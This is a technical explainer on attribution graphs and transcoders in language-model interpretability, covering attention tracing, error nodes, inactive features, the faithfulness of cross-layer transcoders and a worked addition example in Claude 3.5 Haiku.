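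The Dallas example shows how easily details get lost. The paper describes a CLT with 2.5 million features, but Neuronpedia lists the linked graph under Google DeepMind's per-layer transcoders. The heading of the results chart also gives a different prompt, "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The probabilities likely belong to the original wording, because "not" naturally follows "is" but would be odd after "in". The difference in transcoders matters more for anyone repeating the experiment, because feature numbers apply only within one set of transcoders. A researcher who copied them from the linked graph and loaded the CLT would change unrelated features.

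## Which parts of the computation do the graphs leave out?

An attribution graph contains the features that are active on a prompt and the information that attention heads copy between tokens. It leaves out how the model computed the attention patterns, whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct, and every inactive feature. On some prompts, these omissions include the step that determines the model's output.

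### Attention without a reason

One of Anthropic's prompts for Claude 3.5 Haiku begins "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally" and breaks off after "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model supplies the missing name, "Sally". In the graph that Ameisen and colleagues computed, features at the first "Sally" have direct edges to the answer, which means attention heads copied the name from that token. The edges don't show why the heads attended to "Sally" rather than "visiting" or "sad".

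Even two-layer models can complete such prompts with induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. In this prompt, the current token is the second "Aunt", so an induction head attends to the token after the first "Aunt". Earlier methods could recover this mechanism, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph might be a step backwards here.

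The gap is harder to fill when the mechanism is unknown. The researchers also asked Haiku in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph for the answer "B" mainly contains a feature for tokens that follow "(B)" and a direct path from the letter itself. It doesn't show how the model picked 1945. The researchers searched manually and found three features that seem to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features were crucial, but the graph couldn't connect them to the attention patterns.

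### Splitting attention scores into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added this missing information to graphs of Haiku. Their method starts from the way a head calculates attention. For a token that receives information, called the query, and a token that might supply it, called the key, the head computes a score from the two residual stream vectors:

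score = x_query · (W x_key)

W is a matrix fixed after training. The head converts the scores of all available tokens into attention weights that sum to 1.

If sparse autoencoders (SAEs) split each vector into features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features. Feature i at the query and feature j at the key contribute

aᵢ × aⱼ × (vᵢ · W vⱼ)

where a is a feature's activation and v is its decoder vector. With activations of 2 and 3 and a fixed product of 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The remaining terms come from constants and reconstruction errors, and all the terms together add up exactly to the score. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already traced individual features into attention scores, but Kamath and colleagues made the step part of a full attribution graph.

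If 100 features are active at each of two tokens, a single head has 10,000 feature pairs for those two tokens alone, so the researchers sort the pairs by size and examine the largest.

A high score doesn't guarantee a high attention weight, because the weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. If three tokens have scores of 3, 0 and 0, the first gets about 91% of the attention. If the second token's score rises to 3, the first token's share falls to 49%. Explaining a high weight may therefore require explaining why the other scores were low. The method calculates those scores, but the researchers have to look through them manually. In many models, including Gemma, Llama and Qwen3, W also depends on the distance between the tokens, so features alone don't fully determine the score.

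The researchers also need to know which heads carried each edge. This is difficult with transcoders, because an edge can span many layers. If a model has ten heads per layer, a signal that crosses five layers can pass through one head or none in each, which gives 11⁵, or 161,051, possible routes. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. The part of an edge from source s to target t that passes through head h is then

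a_s × a_t × (v_t · M_h v_s) × (attention weight of h)

where M_h is the fixed matrix that the head applies to what it copies.

The disadvantage is that SAEs, unlike transcoders, leave contributions through an MLP nonlinear, so these contributions may hold only for the prompt at hand. The researchers also tried two methods that keep the transcoders, one with a transcoder-like replacement for attention and one with SAEs on the attention outputs. In both, errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graph.

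### What the attention scores revealed

In the Aunt Sally prompt, two sets of heads work in sequence. The first set carries information from the first "Aunt" to the "Sally" after it, which marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt. Their scores come mainly from pairs that combine a first-name feature at "Sally" with a feature at "Aunt" for titles that precede names. The second set carries "Sally" to the end of the prompt. Their scores are higher for names, especially those of aunts and uncles.

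To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the calculation of attention scores in the second set of heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to change between 3% and 10% of the model's heads for this. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many, probably because later heads otherwise compensate for the change. They did not establish how the model chooses between several aunts in the same text.

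In the World War II question, the heads that carry "B" to the answer always tend to attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, and they do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers confirmed the role of these features by weakening them at the "1945" option and adding them to a wrong option, which changed the model's answer.

A third example shows that a standard graph may reveal little even when it contains the right features. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Both answers trace back to fairly similar features at "banana", and the differences between those features don't explain why the answers differ. The important difference is in the attention heads. Some, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match,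 while discordance heads do so when they clash. A standard graph hides this difference because it adds the contributions of all heads together.

The researchers then weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, only in the input these heads use to compute their queries. Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18+5=23. The researchers found no clear evidence in either case for the mechanism they had expected, in which the model first works out the right answer and then compares it with the one in the question.

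### Sparse attention units

The OpenMOSS team replaces attention layers with more readable units. An attention head can perform several unrelated functions, and a function can be spread across several heads. The team calls this attention superposition, by analogy with superposition in neurons. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), which imitates an attention layer with thousands of small units, only a few of which are active on each token.

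A Lorsa unit has its own attention pattern A, but it moves a single number instead of a long vector. At token i, its activation is

zᵢ = sum over available tokens j of Aᵢⱼ × (w · xⱼ)

The vector w determines what the unit reads from each token, and the unit adds zᵢ times a fixed output vector to the residual stream. Suppose a unit gives one token 70% of its attention and reads a value of 4 there, and gives another 30% and reads a value of 1 there. Its activation is 2.8 + 0.3 = 3.1, with 2.8 coming from the first token and 0.3 from the second.

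The first test with both Lorsas and transcoders, on a two-layer language model, produced a clear graph of induction, but the model was too limited to show much else. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) then applied both to Leela Chess Zero, a network that plays at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. Its tokens are the 64 squares of the board. One Lorsa unit, for example, is active on squares that the player's own bishop can reach and gets its input from the bishop's square. This description was correct for 86% of the activations checked.

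Three chess players rated how consistently features responded, on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which type they were rating. Transcoder features scored 4.15 on average, Lorsa units 3.73 and the original MLP neurons 2.05. The players did not see which squares supplied a unit's input, so the test may understate how readable Lorsa units are. The graphs also suggested why the network made one of its mistakes. In a position with checkmate in one move, the network gave the mating move a probability of 28.8% and a different pawn capture 35.8%. The researchers traced this to features that overrated a pawn's defensive role.

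In February 2026, OpenMOSS introduced complete replacement models, which combine transcoders with Lorsas, according to the news log of its open-source training library, *Llamascopium*. Neuronpedia can use a set of transcoders and Lorsas to compute graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, as its *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes. In these graphs, triangles represent Lorsa units and circles represent transcoder features. When a user selects a triangle, a panel lists the features and pairs of features that contributed most to its attention score. For the Aunt Sally prompt, a user can look up which features led a unit to attend to "Sally". However, the panel describes the Lorsa unit's attention, which could differ from that of the model's original heads.

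The extra detail makes graphs much larger. The Lorsa set for Qwen3-1.7B has about 16,000 units per layer, with 64 active on each token, which gives 1,792 attention nodes per token across the model's 28 layers. Five tokens would produce 8,960 attention nodes, which exceeds circuit-tracer's default limit of 7,500 feature nodes even without any transcoder features.

Lorsas are also hard to train well. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that a substantial fraction of their parameters are dead after training. Attention outputs vary mostly in a small number of directions, so many randomly initialised units start in directions where there is little to learn. Initialising groups of units from the model's attention heads sharply reduced the number of dead parameters and lowered the reconstruction error. Researchers can train Lorsas for other models with Llamascopium,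 but each attention layer they replace adds a source of error to the graph.

### Other ways to simplify attention

A different approach is to change the model so that its attention is easier to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further until most of its attention connections have no effect, then computes graphs with a CLT. Accounting for 90% of an average edge took 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in the original. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", it took five heads instead of more than forty. Computing a graph took several minutes instead of several hours. But these graphs describe the retrained model, and the original GPT-2 may reach its answers differently.

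*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) replaces all 48 attention and MLP weight matrices in GPT-2 Small with products of sparse matrices. Errors built up over the 12 layers and left the model with a prediction loss of 3.90. Further training of the remaining weights lowered the loss to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a model trained with equally sparse weights from the start. The replacement needed 20.6 million training tokens in total, compared with 2.88 billion for the other model. The loss measures only how well the replacement predicts text, so it is weak evidence that the replacement processes a prompt the same way GPT-2 Small does.

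Researchers can also try to describe attention patterns directly. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) replaces the patterns of individual heads with short, automatically written programs, starting with the heads that the programs match best. Predictions got worse as more heads were replaced, but much more slowly than with programs from the wrong category. Those programs raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads. In GPT-2, heads in the early layers were generally the hardest to imitate. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* runs the original model once, without replacing any part of it, and looks for the small part of each token's vector that causes a head to attend from one token to another.

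### Where errors end a trace

Paths stop at error nodes, so even small errors at each step can cut off a large share of them. In graphs from the best CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained, errors supplied only about 10% of the input at a typical step. But the average path was roughly four steps long, so 38% of the influence on the output traced back to error nodes.

On unusual prompts, errors can take up nearly the whole graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a misspelled, randomly capitalised request for an Office macro that searches for passwords, and Haiku refused. The graph contains refusal features at the end of the prompt, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes. The graph therefore doesn't show whether Haiku recognised the request for passwords or reacted to something else, such as the strange spelling. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the transcoder did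 badly because the prompt is unlike typical text. People who try to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual text, so graphs may be least complete on some of the prompts that safety researchers most want to understand.

Errors can also block a trace on an ordinary prompt. For the World War II question, Kamath and colleagues tried to trace what activated the "correct answer" features. They found input from features for 1945 and the end of the war, but error nodes hid how information from other tokens contributed.

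Part of the error comes from the limited size of transcoders, which can't have a feature for every concept the model represents. Ameisen and colleagues found that adding features improved their graphs, with diminishing returns. The error is part of the MLP's output to the residual stream, not random noise, and it affects later layers as the rest of that output does. One error node may combine several missing features, some that promote the answer and others that suppress it, but its edges show only their total effect.

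These gaps can be easy to overlook in a finished diagram. The annotated Dallas graph contains no error nodes, but before selection and pruning, a graph of that prompt has up to 286. Each error node has a layer, a token and an influence score, so a researcher can check where the most influential ones are. If they are concentrated on one word, replacing it with a more common word might give a more complete graph.

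Inaccurate feature labels also lose information, and error nodes don't represent this loss. Ameisen and colleagues write that their feature descriptions are typically much too coarse to predict exactly when a feature is active. So even a path made up entirely of features can leave out part of the reason for the answer.

### Features that stay inactive

A feature may be inactive because other features suppressed it, and its inactivity can determine the answer. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found "can't answer" features in Haiku that are active by default in a chat until features for familiar names suppress them.

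The following made-up numbers show how this works for one such feature, with a JumpReLU threshold of 2:

| | Familiar name | Unfamiliar name |
|---|---|---|
| Input from features active on most chat prompts | +5 | +5 |
| Input from features for familiar names | −4 | 0 |
| Total input | 1 | 5 |
| Activation | 0 | 5 |

With the unfamiliar name, the feature is active and appears in the graph as a reason for the refusal. With the familiar name, the graph omits both the feature and the −4 that kept it inactive. Pruning may also remove the features for familiar names if they have little other influence, because the graph doesn't count their role in preventing a refusal. Without those features, the model would have declined to answer.

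The same gap appears when a model invents a fact. A graph can show which features raised the score of the invented word, but not why the "can't answer" features stayed inactive, which may be the more important question.

A researcher who suspects that a particular inactive feature matters can add it to the graph and compute its incoming edges. Contrasting pairs of prompts can suggest which feature to add, but the researcher has to know what contrast to look for. Ameisen and colleagues propose a more automatic search, which switches off active features and records which inactive ones become active. In the example, removing the input from familiar names would raise the total from 1 to 5 and reveal the "can't answer" feature.

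This search could miss a feature that two other features suppress. If each contributed −4, the total would be −3, and removing either one would raise it only to 1, still below the threshold. For a prompt with a thousand active features, testing every pair would take about 500,000 runs.

A researcher could also look for suppression in the fixed weights between features. Many of these weights have no effect in practice, but filtering them out by keeping only pairs of features that are often active together would also discard the suppressive connections. A feature is rarely active at the same time as one that reliably suppresses it.

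## Does the traced circuit match what the model does?

The steps that do appear in an attribution graph can also be wrong, because the graph describes the transcoder-based stand-in rather than the model itself. Researchers have checked for such mistakes by switching features off in the real model, by tracing a task whose circuit was already partly known, and by building tiny models in which they chose every step. Graphs predict the nearby effects of a change fairly well. But a transcoder can reproduce a model's activity perfectly and still skip one of its steps, and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) seem especially prone to this.

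### Switching features off

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether a feature's influence in the graph predicts its effect in the real model. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Influence along all paths predicted the size of the change best, followed by the feature's direct edge to the output. The feature's activation was the worst predictor.

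They then tested pairs of features, comparing the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph with the proportional change in the later feature's activation when they switched the earlier one off. The rank correlation averaged 0.72 over the 20 prompts. A value of 1 would mean that the graph and the experiment rank the pairs identically, and 0 would mean no relation. In three example graphs, few pairs had a strong influence in the graph but no effect in the experiment, or the reverse.

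Part of this agreement comes from direct edges, which Ameisen and colleagues say are "nearly forced" to pass such a test. The 0.72 covers both these edges and effects that travel through other features, which are the real test. The measure also ignores signs, so a pair would still count as agreement if the graph showed one feature raising another and the experiment showed it lowering that feature by the same amount.

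The correlation avoids one weakness of the case studies, in which Ameisen and colleagues usually reported the layer range with the largest effect. For the correlation, they always changed each feature at its own layer and the next two.

The case studies also test only coarse predictions, such as whether a group of features goes up or down. For the sum 36+59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, as expected from the graph, and the last digit is what the model would get by adding 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91.

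Ameisen and colleagues also compared the local replacement model with the original by making the same change in both, freezing the attention patterns, and measuring how the residual stream changed at each later layer. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

The agreement got worse with each further layer. The sizes of the changes diverged even more than their directions, possibly because the local replacement model's normalisation divisors are fixed and can't grow to limit a change. A graph therefore predicts a feature's effects more reliably over the next few layers than at the end of a long chain.

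Larger transcoders reconstruct the model's activity more accurately, but as the number of features grew, the directions matched slightly less well and the sizes much less well. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) matched the directions about as well as CLTs. PLTs had lower error than CLTs one layer after the change, but in the largest versions their error grew slightly faster over the following layers.

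Even so, interventions are a better check than the graph alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that they are partly independent of the transcoder, because researchers measure the effect in the original model's output, as in the California swap. If the transcoder misrepresented the model's computation, it would tend to predict effects that don't appear.

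There is also some evidence from image generators that graphs pick out useful features. *DifFRACT* compares two ways of choosing which features to change to correct a colour bias. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, changing features that the graph linked together corrected the bias more often than changing features that were merely active together. It also destroyed the object less often, though still a third of the time.

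### A task with a known circuit

Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small has to continue with a number above 11. In 2023 Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien partly worked out how it does this. They found MLP neurons that together lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise the scores of later ones. Dunefsky and colleagues revisited the task with PLTs in 2024.

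Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained a CLT with about 590,000 features and traced the 1711 prompt. It took the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely answers. For every possible starting year, it then calculated how much each of these features raised or lowered the score of every possible end year, as Hanna and colleagues had done for neurons.

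The graph contained features suited to the task. Some of the most influential made later years more likely and earlier ones less likely, with the boundary around 12 or 15, which fits a war that began in 1711. In ordinary text, these features were active just before the larger numbers in a sequence. One also responded to a date in Roman numerals, and another to prices and percentages.

However, several features behaved quite differently from the neurons. In a general greater-than mechanism, the boundary between lowered and raised years moves with the starting year. Goodfire's features often had a fixed boundary, or worked only for a few starting years:

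| Starting years for which the feature has an effect | Effect on the end year |
|---|---|
| Nearly all | Raises years above 12, especially those above 60 |
| 6 to 14 | Raises years from 10 to about 30, lowers later ones |
| 11 only | Raises years around 11 |
| Below 27 | Raises years below 27, lowers later ones |
| Odd years | Raises even years, lowers odd ones |

The feature in the first row had the strongest edge to "18", but it raises "62" even for a war that began in 1790. The fourth feature favours small numbers whatever the order of the years, the opposite of what the task needs. The last feature has no clear counterpart in the earlier account. It also responds to "and" in "pros and cons", so it may represent contrast in general.

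These differences don't prove that the CLT is wrong. Many features that each cover a few starting years could together produce the same behaviour as a general comparison. Goodfire also picked its features from a single prompt, which favours any that happen to suit 1711, while Hanna and colleagues combined results from many prompts to choose their components. And Goodfire measured only each feature's direct effect on the scores, so a feature that works mainly through later ones could look less relevant than it is. The replication shows that a CLT can find relevant features quickly, but it doesn't show that a CLT recovers the mechanism Hanna and colleagues described.

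### A transcoder that memorises

A transcoder can produce the same result as the model by a different procedure, just as different algorithms can sort the same list. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) argues that transcoders have limited room to differ from the model because they must reproduce the output of every layer. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to match each other's memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm. But a transcoder can still compute the output of a single layer differently from the model.

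Olah's example is a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. It needs two neurons for each number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For 3 this gives 3 + 0, and for −3 it gives 0 + 3. A transcoder trained on random lists with many entries set to zero learned almost exactly these two parts for each number.

Olah then repeated one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, many times in the training data. When this list made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a separate feature for it. The original layer treats the list like any other, so the transcoder had memorised something that the model had not. The sparsity penalty encourages this, because the memorised solution needs only one active feature for the list, while the correct solution needs three. More repetition or a stronger penalty made such features more likely.

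Suppose the memorised feature's activation is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), and it adds that amount to each of the first three outputs. If no other feature is active, the results are:

| First three inputs | Original layer | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |

On the repeated list, the transcoder makes no error, but a graph would show every output depending on all three inputs when each depends on only one. Language models do memorise some training text, so a feature like this can also be correct. The graph doesn't show whether the model or the transcoder did the memorising.

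The Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, can tell the two apart. In the original layer, changing one input affects only the matching output, whereas the memorised feature makes one input affect all three. Olah added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians, which removed the memorised feature but left the features for the three individual inputs slightly off.

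Olah describes the work as preliminary and doesn't recommend matching the Jacobian perfectly. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons, those neurons also represent other features, so the Jacobian includes small effects from those features that a readable transcoder should leave out. A transcoder could also lower the penalty for Jacobian mismatch without becoming more faithful to the model, by using features that have large weights but are barely active.

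Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's in a real model, Gemma 3 4B. In layer 22, the similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. Features that closely resemble single neurons alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. Some mismatch is expected for the reason Olah gives, but it is unclear how much.

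Testbeds with known parts give a more direct comparison. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a transcoder recovered the true parts of one testbed much less accurately than it reproduced their output. Its output error was 1%, but its output vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.709 with the true ones. The decoder vectors of a sparse autoencoder did worse, at 0.465.

### How a cross-layer transcoder skips a step

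CLTs have more room than PLTs to diverge from the model's computation, because a CLT feature in an early layer can supply part of a later layer's output without using anything the model computed in between. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) built a small model to show how this can produce an unfaithful circuit.

The model receives four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c also differs from d. The researchers set the weights by hand so that this takes two steps. The first layer computes four intermediate values:

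e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer combines them into the answer:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and c are 1 while b and d are −1, then e and g are both 1 and the answer is ReLU(2 − 1) = 1. If d changes to 1, g drops to 0 and so does the answer.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Eight first-layer features produced all the outputs by acting as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four input combinations that make the statement true, and wrote the right values to both layers at once. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false.

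A graph from this CLT would therefore show paths directly from the inputs to the answer, with none through e, f, g and h. In the real model, the answer depends entirely on those four values, and blocking them from reaching the second layer prevents the model from producing a 1. PLTs trained on the same model also reproduced it perfectly, but their second-layer features take e, f, g and h as input, as the real second layer does.

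The sparsity penalty rewards the shortcut. In Anthropic's recipe, the cost of an active feature depends on the length of all its decoder vectors joined together. If each decoder vector has length 1, joining four of them gives a length of √4 = 2. For features with an activation of 1, and ignoring the point at which the penalty levels off, the costs are:

| Layers that need an output | One feature that writes to all of them | A separate feature for each |
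|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 3 | 9 |

The levelling off reduces the penalty for using a single feature even further. TopK only counts active features, so the additional decoder vectors don't count toward its limit. The same advantage lets a CLT replace a chain of Copenhagen features with a single one. The training objective doesn't distinguish between a signal that several layers repeat and a step that one layer computes and the next one uses.

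One objection is that shortcuts usually need many more features. A transcoder can act as a lookup table for 16 possible inputs, but it can't have a feature for every possible sentence. Lange and colleagues accept that a language model's richer inputs might force a CLT to keep the intermediate steps.

Another objection is that the steps matter only if getting them wrong leads to wrong predictions. One reader of the study suggested giving the toy model inputs other than 1 and −1 to see whether the CLT fails on them. Lange and colleagues welcomed the test but consider faithfulness a stronger requirement. Two systems can multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Comparing their answers won't reveal the difference, but an intervention can. In the toy model, blocking the intermediate values changes the answer on ordinary inputs,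 and the CLT's graph doesn't show this.

The toy model also shows that matching outputs don't rule out a missing step, since its CLT missed one and still agreed with the original on every input. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) compares circuits in models of four sizes and finds one type missing at 0.6 billion parameters. The replacement model for that size agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens, and the paper takes this as ruling out the transcoders as the cause. Agreement that high makes a badly trained transcoder unlikely, but the transcoders could still have missed a step.

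### Signs of skipping in real models

Nobody fully knows the true circuits of a real language model, so Lange and colleagues looked for indirect evidence. If CLTs shift computation into early features, more features should be active in the early layers. They trained a CLT and PLTs on GPT-2 Small with the same settings (10,000 features per layer and 100 million tokens of text). The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the PLTs had similar numbers in every layer. They also trained the PLTs jointly, so joint training can't explain the difference.

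The CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B-Base only partly match this pattern. Most of their active features were in the middle layers, and a JumpReLU version peaked in the same layer as Cross-Layer TopK. But the third layer had 13.8 active features per token, nearly as many as the peak of 14.4, even though early layers are easy to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues connect this to how easily features can write to later layers. In this larger model, the CLT seems to favour early features, but not enough to put most of its active features in the early layers.

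Lange and colleagues also compared two sets of Gemma 2 2B graphs, one built with Hanna and Piotrowski's CLT and the other with Google DeepMind's PLTs. The prompts were split equally between memorised texts such as software licences, prompts written by hand, and random sentences from the internet. The study reports 60 prompts in its text but 45 in a figure caption. For each graph, the researchers added up the positive contributions to the most likely next token, layer by layer. The total rose steadily with depth in the PLT graphs, but nearly all of it came from the first two layers in the CLT graphs.

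This comparison is harder to interpret than the one on GPT-2. Different teams trained the two sets of transcoders, so they differ in more than their design. A CLT that works as intended should also rely more on early layers, because it represents a repeated signal with the first feature in the chain. The two designs divide the computation among layers very differently, but the result doesn't show which division is closer to the model's.

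The Copenhagen example has the same ambiguity. In the PLT graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then strengthen each other through several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this mutual strengthening. Ameisen and colleagues write that if the original model does work this way, the CLT is unfaithful on this prompt.

Shabalin and Piotrowski report a preliminary finding that, in the two public CLTs they examined, the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. They take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections don't reflect the original computation. However, a feature that correctly summarises the work of neurons in several layers would also not resemble any one of them.

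### Two accounts of the MIT licence

Lange and colleagues began the study because findings that seemed reliable with PLTs often did not appear with CLTs. Their main example is the MIT licence, a short legal text that accompanies much free software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B continues with "sell" almost every time.

The PLT graph has two important groups of features at "or". One promotes forms of the word "sell", such as "sold" and "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, such as "build" or "install". Together they promote "sell" specifically. Some edges run directly from the words of the licence to the "sell" group, and these edges may be the memorised part. On this account, the model combines general grammatical patterns with a small correction from memory.

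The CLT graph also has a feature for "sell" and one that is active at every comma in this list of verbs. Both get most of their input directly from features in the first two layers, and those features mostly identify single words or are active on almost any text. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the present-tense group. If the CLT graph is right, the model recites the licence from memory.

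To check that the present-tense features were real, the researchers had a language model write 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without them. The features were active in the expected place on 11 of the first 20 and on none of the other 20. Multiplying their activations by −0.7 changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling". The same change also produced "-ing" forms, such as "publishing" and "printing", on a licence the researchers made up.

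The made-up licence is the most persuasive part of this evidence, since Gemma can't have memorised it. The experiment shows that these features can control the form of the verb in the real model, which we would have no reason to expect from a graph that leaves them out. But changing a feature can affect the output even if that feature wasn't the reason for the original answer. Lange and colleagues concede that the model might use a lookup table here, and that the PLTs might have added steps that don't exist.

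One reader objected that the example shows only that this CLT missed a feature. Lange and colleagues answered that the sparsity penalty makes such gaps systematic, and that they were working on more cases. The toy model and the argument about the sparsity penalty support a general tendency, but one example involving a single licence can't show how often such gaps change the explanation of a real prompt. The ICML 2026 abstract still describes the evidence from language models as preliminary.

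The most direct remedy would be to change the penalty. If training added up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors separately, the penalty for writing to four layers would be 4 instead of 2, the same as for four separate features. Lange and colleagues proposed this but had not tried it. Someone who had tried it while training CLTs for Qwen3 replied that it barely changed how active features were spread over the layers, and that it made the features' typical activations vary more, so the penalty became harder to tune. The spread over layers is only an indirect measure, and they did not report whether the graphs became more faithful.

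Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In a model with 80 layers, a limit of five layers would reduce the number of layer pairs that need decoder vectors from 3,240 to about 400. Training would then take much less compute. Features could still skip steps within those five layers, but a signal that persists through the whole model would again need a chain of features.

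### Do two transcoders for the same model agree?

The licence example compares two designs, but even two transcoders of the same design can differ. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of per-layer transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random numbers at the start of training. They counted a feature as shared if the other transcoder had a feature whose encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own.

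| Features in each transcoder | Shared features | Share of all features | Share of all activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | about 31% | 29.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | about 8% | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | about 2% | 13.7% |

Most features had no close match in the second transcoder. Transcoders about 30 times as wide shared only slightly more than twice as many features. In most pairs, more than half of the shared features closely resembled single neurons of the original MLP.

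Features that don't resemble neurons may depend heavily on their random starting values. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, the encoder vectors of these features still had a median similarity of 0.48 to their starting values after training, while features that resembled neurons had moved almost completely away from theirs. The training method also matters, because in a comparable JumpReLU transcoder most features still in use had moved a long way, whether or not they resembled neurons.

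Two transcoders with different features can still give the same explanation. One might represent Texas with six features and another with four quite different ones, but a researcher who groups each set would draw the same path from Dallas to Austin. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared individual features in one layer, so their results don't show how often grouped circuits agree. The results do show that a single feature in a graph is weak evidence of a distinct part of the model, unless it reappears in a second transcoder or passes an intervention test.

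When a PLT graph contains an intermediate step that a CLT graph doesn't, Lange and colleagues suggest preventing the later layer from reading the supposed intermediate signal while the earlier layer works as usual. The model's answer should stay the same if the layers only repeat the same signal, but change if the later layer uses it to compute something new. In the second case, the CLT graph has skipped a step.

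## Does a circuit found on one prompt hold for other prompts?

An attribution graph records a single run of a model, whereas an algorithm covers every input. The graph's edges depend on how active each feature was on that prompt and where the attention heads attended, and inactive features don't appear. The graph for 36+59 shows how a model reached 95, but it doesn't show how the model would compute 47+28.

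A researcher can try to close that gap by tracing many prompts, or by reading the fixed weights between features, which are the same on every prompt. Both approaches work well for two-digit addition. They work less well on ordinary text, where features are often too narrow to recur from one prompt to the next and many of the fixed weights have no real effect.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

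Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Early features represent each number by its last digit, its exact value and its rough size. The computation then splits into parallel paths. On one, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination of digits, which activates features for a sum ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum with varying precision and arrive at about 92. The paths meet near the end, at features for a sum ending in 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

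Interventions showed that the paths are largely separate. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number weakened the later steps on the last-digit path but left the rough-size path mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features had the reverse effect. Suppressing the features for 6 plus 9 spread Haiku's answers over a range of about five numbers, which is consistent with the model still computing the rough size of the sum but not its last digit.

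### All 10,000 sums

The researchers then ran the prompt with every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted each feature's activity on a grid, with the first number along one side and the second along the other. A feature that responds to a particular sum appears as a diagonal line, because pairs with the same sum, such as 1+4, 2+3 and 3+2, lie on the same diagonal. A feature that responds to a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 would appear as 100 evenly spaced points.

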